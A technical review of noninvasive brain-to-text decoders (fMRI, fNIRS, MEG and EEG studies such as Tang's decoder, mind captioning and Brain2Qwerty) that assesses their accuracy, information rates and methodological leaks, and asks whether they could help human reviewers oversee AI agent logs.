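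Yin and colleagues tested their decoder and Tang's on the same data, so the two can be compared more directly than usual. On BLEU-1, which counts shared words, their decoder scored 35.0 and 32.5 for two participants, against 22.3 and 23.1 for Tang's. On BERTScore, which is supposed to reflect meaning, it scored 82.9 and 83.5, against 80.8 and 81.3 for Tang's. An older decoder, BrainLLM, had already reached 83.3 and 83.4 on BERTScore. The new decoder therefore gets noticeably more of the words right but barely improves on meaning. It scored below 2 out of 100 for matching runs of four words in both participants, so it almost never reproduces a phrase.

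Guo and colleagues took the broadest approach, using fMRI, MEG and EEG recordings from 159 people across four languages. Their median word error rate is about 80%, or four errors for every five words, and their median BLEU-1 is about 0.35. The error rate is lower than Tang's, but the participants, recordings and stories were different.

A generated caption can also score well because it resembles captions in general. Lee, Kim and colleagues warn in *BIT-LLM* that when a large language model writes a caption from an fMRI scan, the scan's influence can fade as the sentence goes on, while the language patterns the model has learned continue to shape the text.

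### Viewed and remembered scenes

*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) decodes scenes instead of speech. Six people each spent about 17 hours in a scanner watching more than 2,000 short videos. Other people had written 20 captions for each video, and a language model turned these captions into features. Horikawa trained linear models to predict the features from brain activity, the reverse of Tang's encoding model.

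The method starts each description with a meaningless placeholder. A second language model replaces and inserts words, and the method keeps the versions whose features best match those decoded from the brain. After 100 rounds, the placeholder has become a sentence. Horikawa measured accuracy by checking whether the sentence resembled the right video's captions more than those of any of 99 other videos. It did about half the time, compared with 1% expected from guessing.

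The participants also recalled 72 of the videos with their eyes closed, and for the best of them the decoder picked out the right one nearly 40% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that fMRI can decode what a person is thinking about rather than seeing or hearing. However, each recall began with a written description of the video, and because blood responds slowly, some activity from reading it could have carried over into the recall. Horikawa acknowledges the problem but points out that descriptions decoded from the reading period were worse, which suggests that the imagery itself mattered.

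These percentages also depend on repetition, since the main results average five viewings or five recalls of each video, though Horikawa reports some success with single recalls. By Wolpaw's formula, 40% accuracy among 100 options conveys about 1.7 bits. Five recalls of at least 12 seconds each take a minute or more, so the best participants conveyed less than two bits a minute. By comparison, pressing "approve" or "reject" can convey up to one bit in about a second.

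Shuffling the words of the decoded sentences made the videos harder to identify, so the sentences seem to capture who did what to whom and not just list objects. But the videos came from the web and mostly showed ordinary events. Horikawa doesn't know whether the method would correctly decode a scene like "a man bites a dog" or produce the more usual "a dog bites a man". This is a serious gap for reviewers, who are looking for unusual events.

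### Why one response covers many words

Zhang and colleagues explain that a brief burst of neural activity changes the fMRI signal for about ten seconds. In that time, someone reading a log at four words a second would read 40 words, but a scanner like the one Tang's team used would take only five images. Each image therefore mixes the responses to dozens of words.

Word order is hard to recover. In "do not delete", the words arrive a quarter of a second apart, but the blood-flow response to each lasts ten seconds, so moving "not" by one place hardly changes the combined signal. A decoder can detect the negation only if it changes how the brain represents the meaning of the whole phrase, and if that change is strong enough to show up among the responses to everything around it. The amount of text is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to estimate how many characters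 a person had heard, and for three participants the correlation between the estimates and the true counts was 0.39, 0.33 and 0.08.

Faster scanning doesn't remove this limit, because it only adds more images of the same slow curve. Horikawa's scanner produced an image every second, twice the rate of the one in the 2023 study, but Horikawa still had to shift the data by four seconds and average over each video. Functional ultrasound, which tracks blood volume with sound waves, can produce about four images a second and resolve details of a third of a millimetre, but Yang and colleagues note that the delay remains at any imaging speed. Denser sensors show more precisely where the blood is flowing, and better language models make better guesses about what the person might have heard, but neither removes the delay.

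Cleaner recordings and more training data are more useful. A model can use the shape of the blood response to separate some of the overlapping words, and it can separate more when there is less noise. But it can't use a signal that hasn't arrived yet, so the output will always trail the thought by several seconds.

Adding a second, faster instrument can get around the problem. Guo and colleagues had both fMRI and MEG recordings of the same 12 people. MEG did better than fMRI on the scores that count words. Combining the two improved the decoded text overall, but it requires two scanners, each too large for an office.

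### What fNIRS adds

fNIRS measures the same blood response as fMRI, so Alexander Huth, who led the 2023 work, said that "our exact kind of approach should translate to fNIRS," though at lower resolution. His comments come from a university release reproduced in Innovation Toronto's *Revealing the stories in people's minds with a brain activity decoder*. In most fNIRS results so far, the decoder chooses from a short list of options.

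Early language decoding with fNIRS was limited. *Online classification of imagined speech using functional near-infrared spectroscopy signals* (2018) describes earlier work that could tell imagined speech from rest, or one imagined task from another. It also notes that the slow blood response makes single nouns harder to decode than whole sentences.

Individual words are still hard to decode from fNIRS. In *Towards semantic reconstruction of individual words from fNIRS using CLIP loss*, Posso-Murillo, Palladino and colleagues (2026) used recordings of seven people who saw photographs of 50 objects and heard the objects' names. For each word, the decoder used one second of signal, starting 6.5 seconds after the photograph appeared. The true word was among its five best guesses 15% of the time, against 10% for random guessing. The decoder ranks only the 50 words in the experiment, although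 the researchers call the test "open-vocabulary". When they held back whole categories of words from training, single-trial performance fell to chance.

A listener who knew only those five guesses would gain about 0.02 bits per word. Each word took 13 seconds, including the rest period, so one bit would take about 12 minutes. The dataset has only about five training examples per word for each person, and more data would probably help. Because participants saw photographs, some of the signal may reflect what the object looked like rather than language.

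Imagined speech is closer to what an overseer would need. *MindGPT*, by Zhang, Alam and colleagues, decoded it with high-density fNIRS, but used only four participants and three set sentences, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Yang and colleagues also describe attempts to generate open-ended sentences from high-density fNIRS. In one such system, participants imagined sentences after seeing a cloud of related words, and the language model Llama 2 generated text guided by the recording. Scores for word overlap and meaning improved significantly for three of four participants, but the decoder may have partly picked up the topic of the word cloud, which the computer already had.

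The best optical results are for films, and they come from high-density diffuse optical tomography, a form of fNIRS that uses many overlapping light paths to build a three-dimensional image. In *Visual Semantic Encoding and Identification of Naturalistic Movies*, Fehner, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) used a cap with 255 light sources and 252 detectors on six people, each of whom watched three and a half hours of film. Tang and Huth were on the team, and the method closely resembles theirs. An encoding model predicts the recording from labels for the objects and actions on screen, and the program picks the clip whose predicted recording best matches the actual one.

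This is a success for the encoding model, since the test clips were not in the training data. But Fehner and colleagues' program chose from a list that always included the right clip, rather than generating text. Participants watched the test film ten times, and accuracy rose with the number of viewings averaged. Two of the six participants gave much weaker results than the others.

*Multisensory naturalistic decoding with high-density diffuse optical tomography* reports the highest accuracy, 94.2% with four options and four minutes of data per decision. The method, template matching, compares a new recording with stored recordings of the same clips, so it can recognise only those clips. Accuracy stayed above chance with trials as short as 15 seconds and with as many as 32 options.

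The table puts the film results beside those of Posso-Murillo and colleagues, who also tested two smaller sets of words.

| What participants saw | What counted as correct | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words with photographs | True word in top 5 of 50 | 15% | 10% |
| 8 words with photographs | True word in top 2 of 8 | 27% | 25% |
| 6 words with photographs | True word in top 2 of 6 | 49% | 33% |
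| 45-second film clips | Right clip out of 12 | 46% | 8% |
| 60-second film clips | Right clip out of 9 | 58% | 11% |
| 90-second film clips | Right clip out of 6 | 68% | 17% |
| 4 minutes of film | Right clip out of 4 | 94.2% | 25% |

The film decoders do far better than the word decoders, but they also have far more signal to work with. Over a minute of film, the blood signal rises and falls repeatedly in a pattern that few other clips would produce, while a single word produces one small rise. Even so, 46% accuracy among 12 clips conveys only 0.72 bits for 45 seconds of film, before counting the time spent on repeat viewings.

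### What either method could convey from someone at work

With a cooperative person and many hours of calibration, fMRI can give a rough account of what that person is hearing, watching or picturing. Much of this is redundant for AI review, because the computer already has the text of any agent's log that a reviewer is reading. It doesn't have the reviewer's opinion of the log, and none of these decoders was trained on opinions. Tang's was trained on stories, and Horikawa's on captions whose writers were told to describe what was visible and leave out emotional reactions. The output of Horikawa's decoder rarely mentions impressions or feelings. Horikawa suggests training on participants' own reports of their experience. That might help, but somebody would first have to collect many honest reports about reactions to AI behaviour from people lying in a scanner.

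fMRI is worse than speaking or typing in almost every respect for sending deliberate messages. The best fMRI text decoders lose names, negations and details that an instruction to an AI system needs. A trained person could probably answer yes or no by switching between two mental tasks, but pressing a button is faster and doesn't require a scanner.

fNIRS is the only one of the two that somebody could wear at a desk, and it conveys less. The simpler caps barely distinguish single words. The dense ones can tell which of a few long clips a person watched, and Fehner and colleagues also needed MRI scans of each participant's head to build the images. On this evidence, an fNIRS cap might reveal which of several long passages engaged a reviewer, if the experiment worked as well for text as for film. It could not pick out the one bad command in a page of ordinary ones, because the responses to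 the neighbouring lines would overlap with it. A slow, coarse signal may be better suited to giving feedback to a learning agent, which can average over many episodes and wait a few seconds for each.

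## Assessing what MEG and EEG can decode

MEG and EEG measure brain activity by the millisecond, so they avoid the blood-flow delay that limits fMRI and fNIRS. The most accurate noninvasive text decoder so far, Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2, uses MEG and gets about six in ten words right. But its participants were typing on a real keyboard, and reviewers who can do that have little need for the decoder. Its usefulness for oversight depends on how much of the decoder's accuracy comes from the finger movements.

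### Matching recordings to speech

Meta's researchers first tried to decode speech that people were hearing. In *Decoding speech perception from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Alexandre Défossez and colleagues used MEG and EEG recordings of people listening to natural speech. They started with an AI model that turns audio into vectors. Science News' *An AI can decode speech from brain activity with surprising accuracy* describes this model as a tool trained to detect words and sentences. They then trained a second network to turn each stretch of brain recording into a vector close to that of the speech the person was hearing. They tested the system on retrieval, which meant picking out the matching speech segment from a large set of candidates.

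Later papers quote different scores for this system. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, give up to 41% with MEG, where guessing would score 0.1%, while d’Ascoli and colleagues give 70%. The two figures probably count different things. A guessing rate of 0.1% implies a single guess among about 1,000 segments, so 41% would be how often the right segment came first, and 70% how often it was in the top ten. (Lévy and colleagues label the 41% a top-10 accuracy, which doesn't fit their guessing rate.)

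Picking the right segment out of 1,000 takes far less information than writing the sentence. By Wolpaw's formula, 41% accuracy among 1,000 options conveys about 3.1 bits. An English word carries 9.77 bits on average, so six words carry about 59. Even if context made two thirds of that predictable, a decoder would still have to get about 20 bits from the brain.

A matching program can also succeed without identifying any words. If only one candidate segment has a long pause in the middle, the program can find it by detecting the silence. The program also needs a set of candidates to choose from. Défossez and colleagues could provide one because they had the audio of everything their participants heard, but nobody has a recording of what a reviewer is about to say.

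Work on listening has since moved from segments to single words, but most of it still tests whether a program can pick the right answer from a set of candidates. In the benchmark that *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) addresses, the program is given each word's start time, which can itself reveal the word, and ranks 50 candidates. The report describes one retrained model in which the scores for some words distinguished the moments when the person heard them, yet those words never reached the top ten, because other words scored even higher.

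Whole sentences are harder to decode. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones, 2025) reports that earlier noninvasive systems had not beaten chance on the standard measures. The paper's method did, with BLEU scores 1.4 to 2.6 times those of earlier work.

### Brain2Qwerty version 1

Lévy and colleagues studied people typing sentences rather than listening to them, and used the keyboard to record each letter and when it was typed. They recruited 35 skilled typists in Spain, all native Spanish speakers, and recorded 20 with MEG and 20 with EEG (five did both) for a little under an hour each.

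In each trial, a sentence of five to eight words appeared on a screen, one word at a time. After a 1.5-second pause, the participant typed it from memory, without being able to correct mistakes. While typing, participants saw only a small square that turned slightly with each keystroke. This kept their eyes still, so the decoder couldn't pick up the eye movements of reading. The experiment used 128 different sentences, and the researchers held back a tenth of them for testing.

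The decoder has three stages. A convolutional network, which looks for short patterns across sensors and time, takes half a second of recording around each keystroke and estimates which of 29 keys the person pressed. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, then revises the estimates for the whole sentence together. Finally, a simple language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia checks how well each character fits the ones before it. The program adds the two scores for each candidate character c:

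$$\text{score}(c) = S_{\text{brain}}(c) + \alpha \, S_{\text{LM}}(c \mid \text{preceding characters})$$

The weight α sets the influence of the language model. Lévy and colleagues tried several values and settled on 5. They print the output of each stage for a sentence that means "the theories reduce the numbers":

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Typed by the participant | LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS |
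| Convolutional network | LAS TANGPAS RE UDNNDL SLINDIIS |
| With transformer | LAS GEOOLAS REDICEN LOS NUMEIOS |
| With language model | LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS |

By the second stage only five letters are wrong, and the language model can repair them because few other Spanish words come close.

In the 2025 preprint, the average character error rate (CER) was 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. Individual participants' error rates with MEG ranged from 19% to 45%. The version that *Nature Neuroscience* published in 2026 has slightly better averages of 29% and 65%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. In Live Science's *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech*, Alexander Huth, whose own research is on fMRI, called the work "a real step in decoding, especially with noninvasive decoding".

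A better network helped much more with MEG than with EEG. Compared with EEGNet, an older network that many EEG researchers use, Brain2Qwerty cut the CER by a factor of 2.25 with MEG but only 1.14 with EEG. The comparison slightly favors Brain2Qwerty because EEGNet had no component for differences between people. Even so, it suggests that the EEG recordings contained little additional information for a better network to extract.

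The decoder also did poorly on words absent from its training sentences. Before the language model stage, its CER on these words was 68% even with MEG, perhaps partly because they tended to be rare. It decoded letters that are rare in Spanish, such as "k" and "w", no better than chance. Agent logs are full of file names, commands and abbreviations, so a reviewer's comments on the logs would contain many unfamiliar words.

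### How much comes from the fingers

Several results suggest that the decoding relies on brain activity that controls movement. Version 1's wrong letters tended to be close to the correct ones on the keyboard, with a correlation of 0.73 between distance and confusion. Sorting the network's internal representations of the keys into two groups separated the left-hand keys exactly from the right-hand keys.

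A simple classifier using MEG correctly identified which hand had pressed a key 74% of the time, and it did best about 40 milliseconds after the press. By then the finger had touched the key, so part of the signal could be the brain's response to that touch. Someone who only imagined typing would not produce that part of the signal.

The signal isn't purely motor. The companion paper, *From Thought to Action* (2025), found that activity related to the context, word, syllable and letter precedes each typed word. However, this doesn't show that a decoder could work without the movements.

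There is good evidence that version 1 uses brain activity and not just the rhythm of the keystrokes. When Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the MEG recordings with artificial signals that kept the timing, balanced accuracy on characters fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, not far above the chance level of 3.45%.

For a reviewer, the obvious alternative to the decoder is the keyboard the participants were using. They hit the wrong key on 3.9% of keystrokes, so about 4% of the characters they typed would have been wrong before any correction. The decoder got 32% of characters wrong using the brain activity behind the same keystrokes.

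The decoder's output is occasionally more accurate than the participant's typing. One participant typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", apparently because the right hand had drifted one key to the left, and the decoder produced the intended sentence, "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS" (the benefit outweighs the risks). Ordinary autocorrect, which doesn't need a scanner, works on the same principle.

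The intended users cannot move their fingers, so a keyboard is not an alternative for them. But training version 1 requires knowing what the person typed and when, which is impossible for somebody who can't type. Lévy and colleagues suggest using imagined typing, or a decoder that works on people it was not trained on. If either worked, a reviewer could in principle write comments with both hands free, but the published error rates are all for real typing.

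### Brain2Qwerty version 2

Version 2 uses far more data from fewer people. Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded nine people with MEG for 10 hours each as they typed 22,000 sentences in total (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, 2026). According to The Decoder, participants heard each sentence, paused and then typed it without seeing the text.

The biggest technical change is that the decoder no longer needs to know when the person pressed each key. *Text Without Typing* describes how it works, again in three steps:

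1. An encoder turns the continuous recording into a sequence of characters, including the spaces. It also produces a vector for each character.
2. An aligner groups the character vectors into words, using the spaces the encoder predicted, and averages them. Its training pulls each average towards the vector that the language model Qwen3 uses for the true word.
3. Qwen3 itself receives the rough characters and the word vectors and writes the corrected sentence. The researchers fine-tuned it on each participant's data and averaged the adjustments.

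The average word error rate (WER) was 39%, and the best participant's was 22%. The Decoder reports that 28% of that participant's sentences were perfect and 47% had at most one wrong word. Meta's announcement, *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), rounds the 47% up to "more than half". Even for this participant, nearly three in four sentences would have needed correction.

Meta compares its 61% word accuracy with 8% for "other non-invasive methods". The 8% matches the fMRI decoder of Tang and colleagues, whose lowest WER was 92%, but that decoder worked on stories people heard, and no fingers were moving. A comparison on the same MEG recordings is more informative. There, the new encoder with version 1's kind of language model already reached 43%, so the fine-tuned Qwen3 accounts for only the last four points. Most of the progress must lie in the encoder and the extra recordings, which Meta's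 researchers expect to go on helping. (AI agents tuned parts of the system.)

### Why word errors fell and character errors rose

The language model made version 2 better at words and worse at letters:

| Output | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| With version 1's language model | 43% | 26% |
| With fine-tuned Qwen3 | 39% | 31% |

An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a reviewer types "keep backup" and the encoder produces "kerp bsckip", which has two wrong words and three character errors. A language model then changes this to the familiar phrase "keep calm", which has only one wrong word but five character errors. Correcting "kerp" removed one word error and one character error. Replacing "bsckip" with "calm" left the number of wrong words unchanged, since that word was already wrong, but raised its character errors from two to five.

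The encoder's errors seem to be clustered. If 28% of characters were wrong at random, fewer than one in five five-letter words would be correct, but the encoder got 45% of words right. Some stretches must therefore be nearly correct and others badly garbled. This gives the language model, Qwen3, many chances both to fix small errors and to write fluent text with little support from the recording.

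The Decoder gives an example from the participant with the worst results, who typed "cars are not allowed on this road". Version 2 produced "had she not fallen down the stairs", in which only "not" is correct. Version 1's language model works on short runs of letters, so its output would probably have been visibly garbled.

The researchers consider the gains in words and meaning more important than the loss in characters, because communication depends on meaning. That is reasonable when the person can see and reject the output, but less so when the message goes straight to an AI system. Someone who receives "kerp bsckip" will ask what it means, while "keep calm" looks like a finished instruction. An oversight tool built this way would need to show the user the text before sending it, or at least report how well the recording supports each word.

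### The dispute over "real time"

Meta calls version 2 "capable of real-time sentence decoding", but The Next Web reported that the system must wait for a full typing session to finish and needs to know when each key is pressed. The Decoder reported that version 2 no longer uses keystroke timing but still cannot decode in real time.

The Next Web's objections apply to version 1. Lévy and colleagues wrote that their model needed recordings aligned to keystrokes and could produce nothing until the end of a trial, which was one sentence long. Version 2 does not assume aligned recordings, as Jayalath and Parker Jones also note. In the abstract by Zhang and colleagues, "real-time" describes the MEG recordings, not the output text. It probably means that version 2 works from the continuous signal, without help from the keyboard. That removes one obstacle to live use but does not demonstrate text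 appearing while someone types. The last step also corrects whole sentences, so even a live version might have to wait for each sentence to end.

Decoding four words in ten incorrectly is a much bigger problem for a reviewer than a delay of one sentence, which would hardly matter. Participants in the first study took 5.7 seconds to type a sentence, and a reviewer could start reading the next log entry in that time.

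### Open text and imagined speech from EEG

EEG is the only fast method that a reviewer could wear at a desk, but its results for open text are poor. In the typing study, even the best EEG participant had a CER of 61%. One of the best-decoded EEG sentences was "LA PRESENCIA DE LOS TIPOS IMPONE LOS RETOS" (the presence of the types imposes the challenges), which was decoded as "LA DECLARADA DE LOS CELOS ERAN A LOS ACTOS". The decoder got the articles and the preposition right, but all three nouns and the verb wrong. Lévy and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Crell and Müller-Putz that used EEG to distinguish only ten letters and still had an error rate of 75.8%.

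Decoders that generate text from the EEG of people reading do no better, and three of them have word error rates above 100%. *BrainECHO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor results to the decoders' reliance on being given the correct preceding words, noise that varies between sessions, and language models that outweigh the brain signal.

Imagined speech would suit a reviewer better, because it needs no movement and no text on a screen. The evidence for decoding it from EEG is weak even for small units of language. Yang and colleagues include an EEG test on vowels in which the decoder was right 21.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

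Part of the difficulty is that inner speech, like any unspoken reaction, is hard to label. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) argues that nobody can collect a dataset that pairs brain activity with a person's spontaneous inner monologue. Researchers can instead tell people which word to repeat silently, but this is slow, the timing is imprecise, and there is no way to check that people complied.

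One EEG study used silent reading as a substitute for unwritten thought. It recorded one participant during about 240,000 word presentations, with no fixed list of words to choose from. Reading solves the labelling problem because the experimenters know exactly which word was on the screen and when. The study leaves open whether a decoder trained on reading would work on thoughts that nobody had written down. With only one participant, it also can't show how well the method would work for anyone else.

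### Spellers and other selection methods

The EEG systems that people can use to communicate present a set of options and detect which one the user is attending to, rather than decoding language. The P300 speller does this with flashing rows and columns. In another common design, each key on an on-screen keyboard flickers at its own rate. The visual cortex responds at the rate of the key the user is looking at, and the decoder detects that rhythm in the EEG.

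Flickering keyboards are the faster kind. Chen, Wang and colleagues reported up to 60 characters a minute, or about 12 words, in *High-speed spelling with a noninvasive brain-computer interface* (2015). At 90% accuracy, the ten-target drawing interface's 0.63 bits per second would come to only about four words a minute, though a language model could raise the rate by predicting the rest of a word.

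Communicating through imagined movement is even slower. A user might imagine moving the left hand to choose one option and the right foot to choose another. Lévy and colleagues quote an accuracy of 43.3% on a public benchmark with four such options, where guessing would score 25%. At that accuracy, each choice conveys 0.11 bits, so a one-bit yes or no answer would take about nine attempts.

Flickering keyboards are a poor fit for a reviewer because they occupy the eyes, which the reviewer needs for reading the log. An eye tracker is also an alternative, since it can detect where someone is looking without recording the brain. A flickering interface would probably be accurate enough for choosing between "approve", "reject" and "escalate", but three ordinary keys would be quicker.

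### Speed compared with implants, keyboards and speech

Implants, which record a better signal, show how well attempted typing can be decoded. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used electrodes in the cortex of two people with paralysis, who attempted the finger movements of typing on a standard keyboard. The system needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration and reached 22 words per minute. The Decoder reports a WER below 2% for typing implants.

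Participants in the first Brain2Qwerty study probably typed at 63 words per minute, which provides a figure for ordinary typing. Lévy and colleagues report an average of 152 characters per minute, but that would be slow for skilled typists and conflicts with their other numbers. The MEG recordings contain about 30,000 words in 5,000 sentences, or six words per sentence, and a sentence took 5.7 seconds to type. That makes 63 words, or about 400 characters, per minute. The lower figure is close to the total number of characters divided by the total recording time, which includes time spent reading and waiting.

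The table adds two earlier implants that Lévy and colleagues cite. The first, by Willett and colleagues, is from 2021, and its speed is converted here at five characters per word. The second is a speech implant by Metzger and colleagues from 2023.

| Channel | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, Lévy and colleagues | About 63 | 3.9% of keystrokes, uncorrected |
| Metzger, speech implant | 79 | 15.2% of characters |
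| Jude and colleagues, typing implant | 22 | Below 2% of words |
| Willett, 2021 implant | About 18 | Below 6% of characters |
| Brain2Qwerty v2, MEG | No live output shown | 39% of words |

The table gives no speed for Brain2Qwerty v2 because its speed depends on how fast the participant types. If its participants typed as fast as those in the first study, it would yield about 38 correct words per minute. That is more than the typing implant's 22, but the comparison is misleading because v2 would also produce 25 wrong words per minute, which the user would have to find among the correct ones and fix. An implant user can send nearly every sentence without corrections.

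Ordinary conversation runs at roughly 150 words per minute, about twice the speed of the fastest implant in the table. A reviewer who can speak or type would lose accuracy by switching to any of these decoders, and would also lose speed with most of them.

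## Checking that a decoder uses the brain signal

A decoder's score can depend as much on a language model, or on clues in the experiment's design, as on the brain recording. Many of those clues, such as the start time of each word, are unavailable outside the laboratory. If a forecaster includes scores that depend on such help, the trend line will show progress that no user would notice.

Researchers can find out where a decoder's score comes from by removing one possible source at a time. Most of these checks need only computing time, not new recordings.

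| Check | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Replace the recordings with noise, then retrain and retest | Scores that need no brain data |
| Shuffle the recordings so that each goes with the wrong text | Scores that need realistic brain data, but not the matching data |
| Run the language model with no recording | Text the language model could have guessed |
| Keep sentences, recording sessions and sometimes people separate between training and test | Memorised material |
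| Remove timing cues, or test a decoder that has nothing else | Words identified by their length |

### Noise in place of EEG

In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained text generators on either real EEG or random numbers, then tested them on both. The scores were about the same in every combination, so the models apparently learned from the text they were trained to produce, not from the EEG.

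Much of the earlier success came from teacher forcing, in which the program gives the model the correct preceding words at each step. If the sentence is "do not delete the backup files", the model receives "do not delete the backup" before it produces "files", even if its own earlier words were wrong. Jo and colleagues found that teacher forcing at least tripled the scores. Without it, the outputs often began "He was...", regardless of the true text. *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025) raises the same concern, that such models memorise patterns instead of learning from the EEG.

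*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) found the same problem in the eight models it tested on ZuCo, the standard public collection of EEG from people reading. In every condition, scores with real EEG were statistically indistinguishable from scores with noise.

Some newer models pass the test. SemKey, which picks the right sentence out of 24 about 16% of the time, does much worse when it receives noise. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) reports that an earlier model's scores did not change when it received noise. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) describes a system that first decodes a few key words from the EEG, in order, and then has a language model write the sentence. Its control tests also indicate that the improvement comes from the decoded words.

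Passing a noise test shows that a decoder uses the recording, but not how much. *From Neural Tokens to Language* (2026) describes a model that writes captions from the EEG of people looking at pictures. The full model scored 36.2 on one text metric and 18.1 with neither EEG nor a predicted label for the object, so half of the score required no brain data.

Shuffling the EEG between pictures reduced the score to 23.9. But this shuffle might pair the EEG of someone looking at a dog with a picture of a plane, so a decoder that recognised only the type of object would also do worse. The paper adds a stricter test that shuffles recordings only within a category. A decoder that recognised only the category would do equally well after that shuffle.

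### Material shared between training and test

Researchers often play the same story to many people. If they then divide the recordings at random, one person's recording of a sentence may go into the training set and another person's recording of the same sentence into the test set. A text generator can memorise the sentence during training and then only has to pick it out at test. Having one person's recordings in both sets causes a different problem, because the network can adapt to that person, and its score is then a poor guide to how well it would work for a new user.

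To prevent the first problem, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues put every copy of a sentence in the same set (*Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants*, 2024, the preprint of their 2025 paper). Jayalath and Parker Jones also kept each recording session within a single set. This matters because recordings from one session share features, such as head position, that have nothing to do with language.

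Even with a clean split, a decoder can identify a sentence from the length of its recording. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced MEG recordings of whole sentences with random noise of the same length, and the decoder's first choice was still right 66.3% of the time. Programs usually pad short recordings with blank values so that all inputs are the same size, and the amount of padding reveals the original length.

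Zhang and colleagues then cut every recording to three seconds and kept each stretch of speech entirely in training or entirely in test. Accuracy on noise fell almost to chance. With real MEG, the decoder picked the right stretch of audio out of 1,464 candidates 44% of the time on one dataset, and out of 825 candidates 22% of the time on another, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. This is good evidence that matching MEG to speech, the approach Meta's researchers introduced in 2023, uses brain activity. But with EEG, accuracy was close to chance.

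On the first dataset, 95.7% of the errors were choices from the wrong sentence. Combining the evidence from all the windows in a sentence raised accuracy from 44% to 52%, while grouping windows at random gave no improvement. The gain is real, but it depends on knowing which windows belong to the same sentence.

### How word timing leaked into MEG decoders

The most consequential flaw concerns the word decoder of d'Ascoli and colleagues, because many later papers build on or test it. The decoder takes a three-second window of MEG or EEG starting at the onset of each word. A convolutional network turns each window into a vector, and a transformer processes all the vectors in a sentence together. This joint processing improved word classification by about 50% on average, apparently because the transformer could use context.

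People usually say several words in three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. Suppose a listener hears "the dog barked", with "the" starting at 0 seconds, "dog" at 0.15 and "barked" at 0.55. If the listener blinks at 1 second, the blink appears 1 second into the window for "the", 0.85 seconds into the window for "dog" and 0.45 seconds into the window for "barked". A network can use these shifts to work out that "the" lasted about 0.15 seconds and "dog" about 0.40, even if it has learned nothing about blinks or language.

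Any recording allows the same calculation. Call two neighbouring windows u and v. To find the interval between their words, a program can slide one window along the other and measure the mismatch at each shift s:

$$E(s) = \sum_{k,t} \big(u_k(t+s) - v_k(t)\big)^2$$

Here k runs over the sensors and t over the time samples. The interval is the shift that gives the smallest mismatch. In the recordings that Jayalath and Parker Jones studied, neighbouring windows shared 90.6% of their samples on average. The interval between word onsets correlated with word duration at 0.90, and duration narrows down which word it is. For example, "the" is nearly always short.

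To measure the effect, Jayalath and Parker Jones trained the decoder on the main listener's data in the LibriBrain100 dataset and tested it on the 50 most frequent words. They then retrained it on an artificial signal of smooth random bumps unrelated to the words, but still cut the windows at the true word onsets. The table gives balanced accuracy, where chance is 2%.

| Input | Joint decoding, overlapping windows | Isolated windows |
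|---|---|---|
| MEG | 22.3% | 9.5% |
| Synthetic signal | 22.0% | 5.8% |

A model that received only the intervals between words reached 22.9%. The brain data therefore added almost nothing to joint decoding.

The two isolated results come from slightly different tests. With MEG, the network decoded one window at a time. With synthetic data, each window had its own random signal, but the network still processed the whole sentence. It could have learned which words tend to come first or last, which is probably why it scored 5.8% rather than the 2% expected from guessing. The 9.5% score with MEG is therefore better compared with guessing, and the difference shows that MEG contains some information about individual words.

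The synthetic results also show that a noise test can miss a leak. If the researchers had tested only with fresh noise in every window, they would have seen accuracy fall from 22.3% to 5.8% and might have concluded that most of the accuracy came from brain activity. A good control has to preserve everything about the input except the brain activity.

Jayalath and Parker Jones found the same pattern in 32 other listeners and in two other datasets of people listening to stories. The joint decoder was also better at words whose duration varied little. When they retrained it on sentences whose windows did not overlap, it did no better than isolated decoding.

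The original results contain further evidence of the flaw. Joint decoding helped in all but two of the nine datasets that d'Ascoli and colleagues used. In those two, words appeared on a screen at a fixed rate, so the intervals carried no information about the words. Stéphane d'Ascoli, the original study's lead author, checked a draft of the paper that describes the flaw.

The leak may also explain some of the decoded text. One true sentence begins "He pushed past the servant and rushed into the drawing room", and the decoder produced "He walked open the stair and brushed into the wooden stair". It got "he", "the", "and" and "into" right but missed nearly all the nouns and verbs. Timing should make short grammatical words like these the easiest to guess.

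### Decoding each word separately

Jayalath and Parker Jones fix the leak by removing the transformer. Their system, SimpleB2T, processes each window separately with a network about a tenth the size of the original. It compares the resulting vector with those of 92 candidate words and turns the similarities into probabilities.

The system can also average the vectors from several recordings of the same word. A language model, Qwen3, then helps to choose between sentences:

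$$S = \sum_i A_i(w_i) + \lambda \log p_{\text{LM}}(w_1,\dots,w_n)$$

$A_i(w_i)$ is how strongly the recordings support word $w_i$ at position $i$, $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the probability the language model assigns to the whole sentence, and $\lambda$ sets the language model's influence.

The test used sentences that a patient might say to hospital staff, such as "Can you open the door?" The listener never heard these sentences. The researchers assembled each one from brain recordings made while the listener heard its words in audiobooks, podcasts and other speech, with up to five recordings per word. Neighbouring windows came from different moments, so they did not overlap. The table shows word error rates (WER) on the 100 core sentences.

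| Input | WER |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Five recordings per word, no language model | 74.3% |
| One recording per word, with language model | 65.6% |
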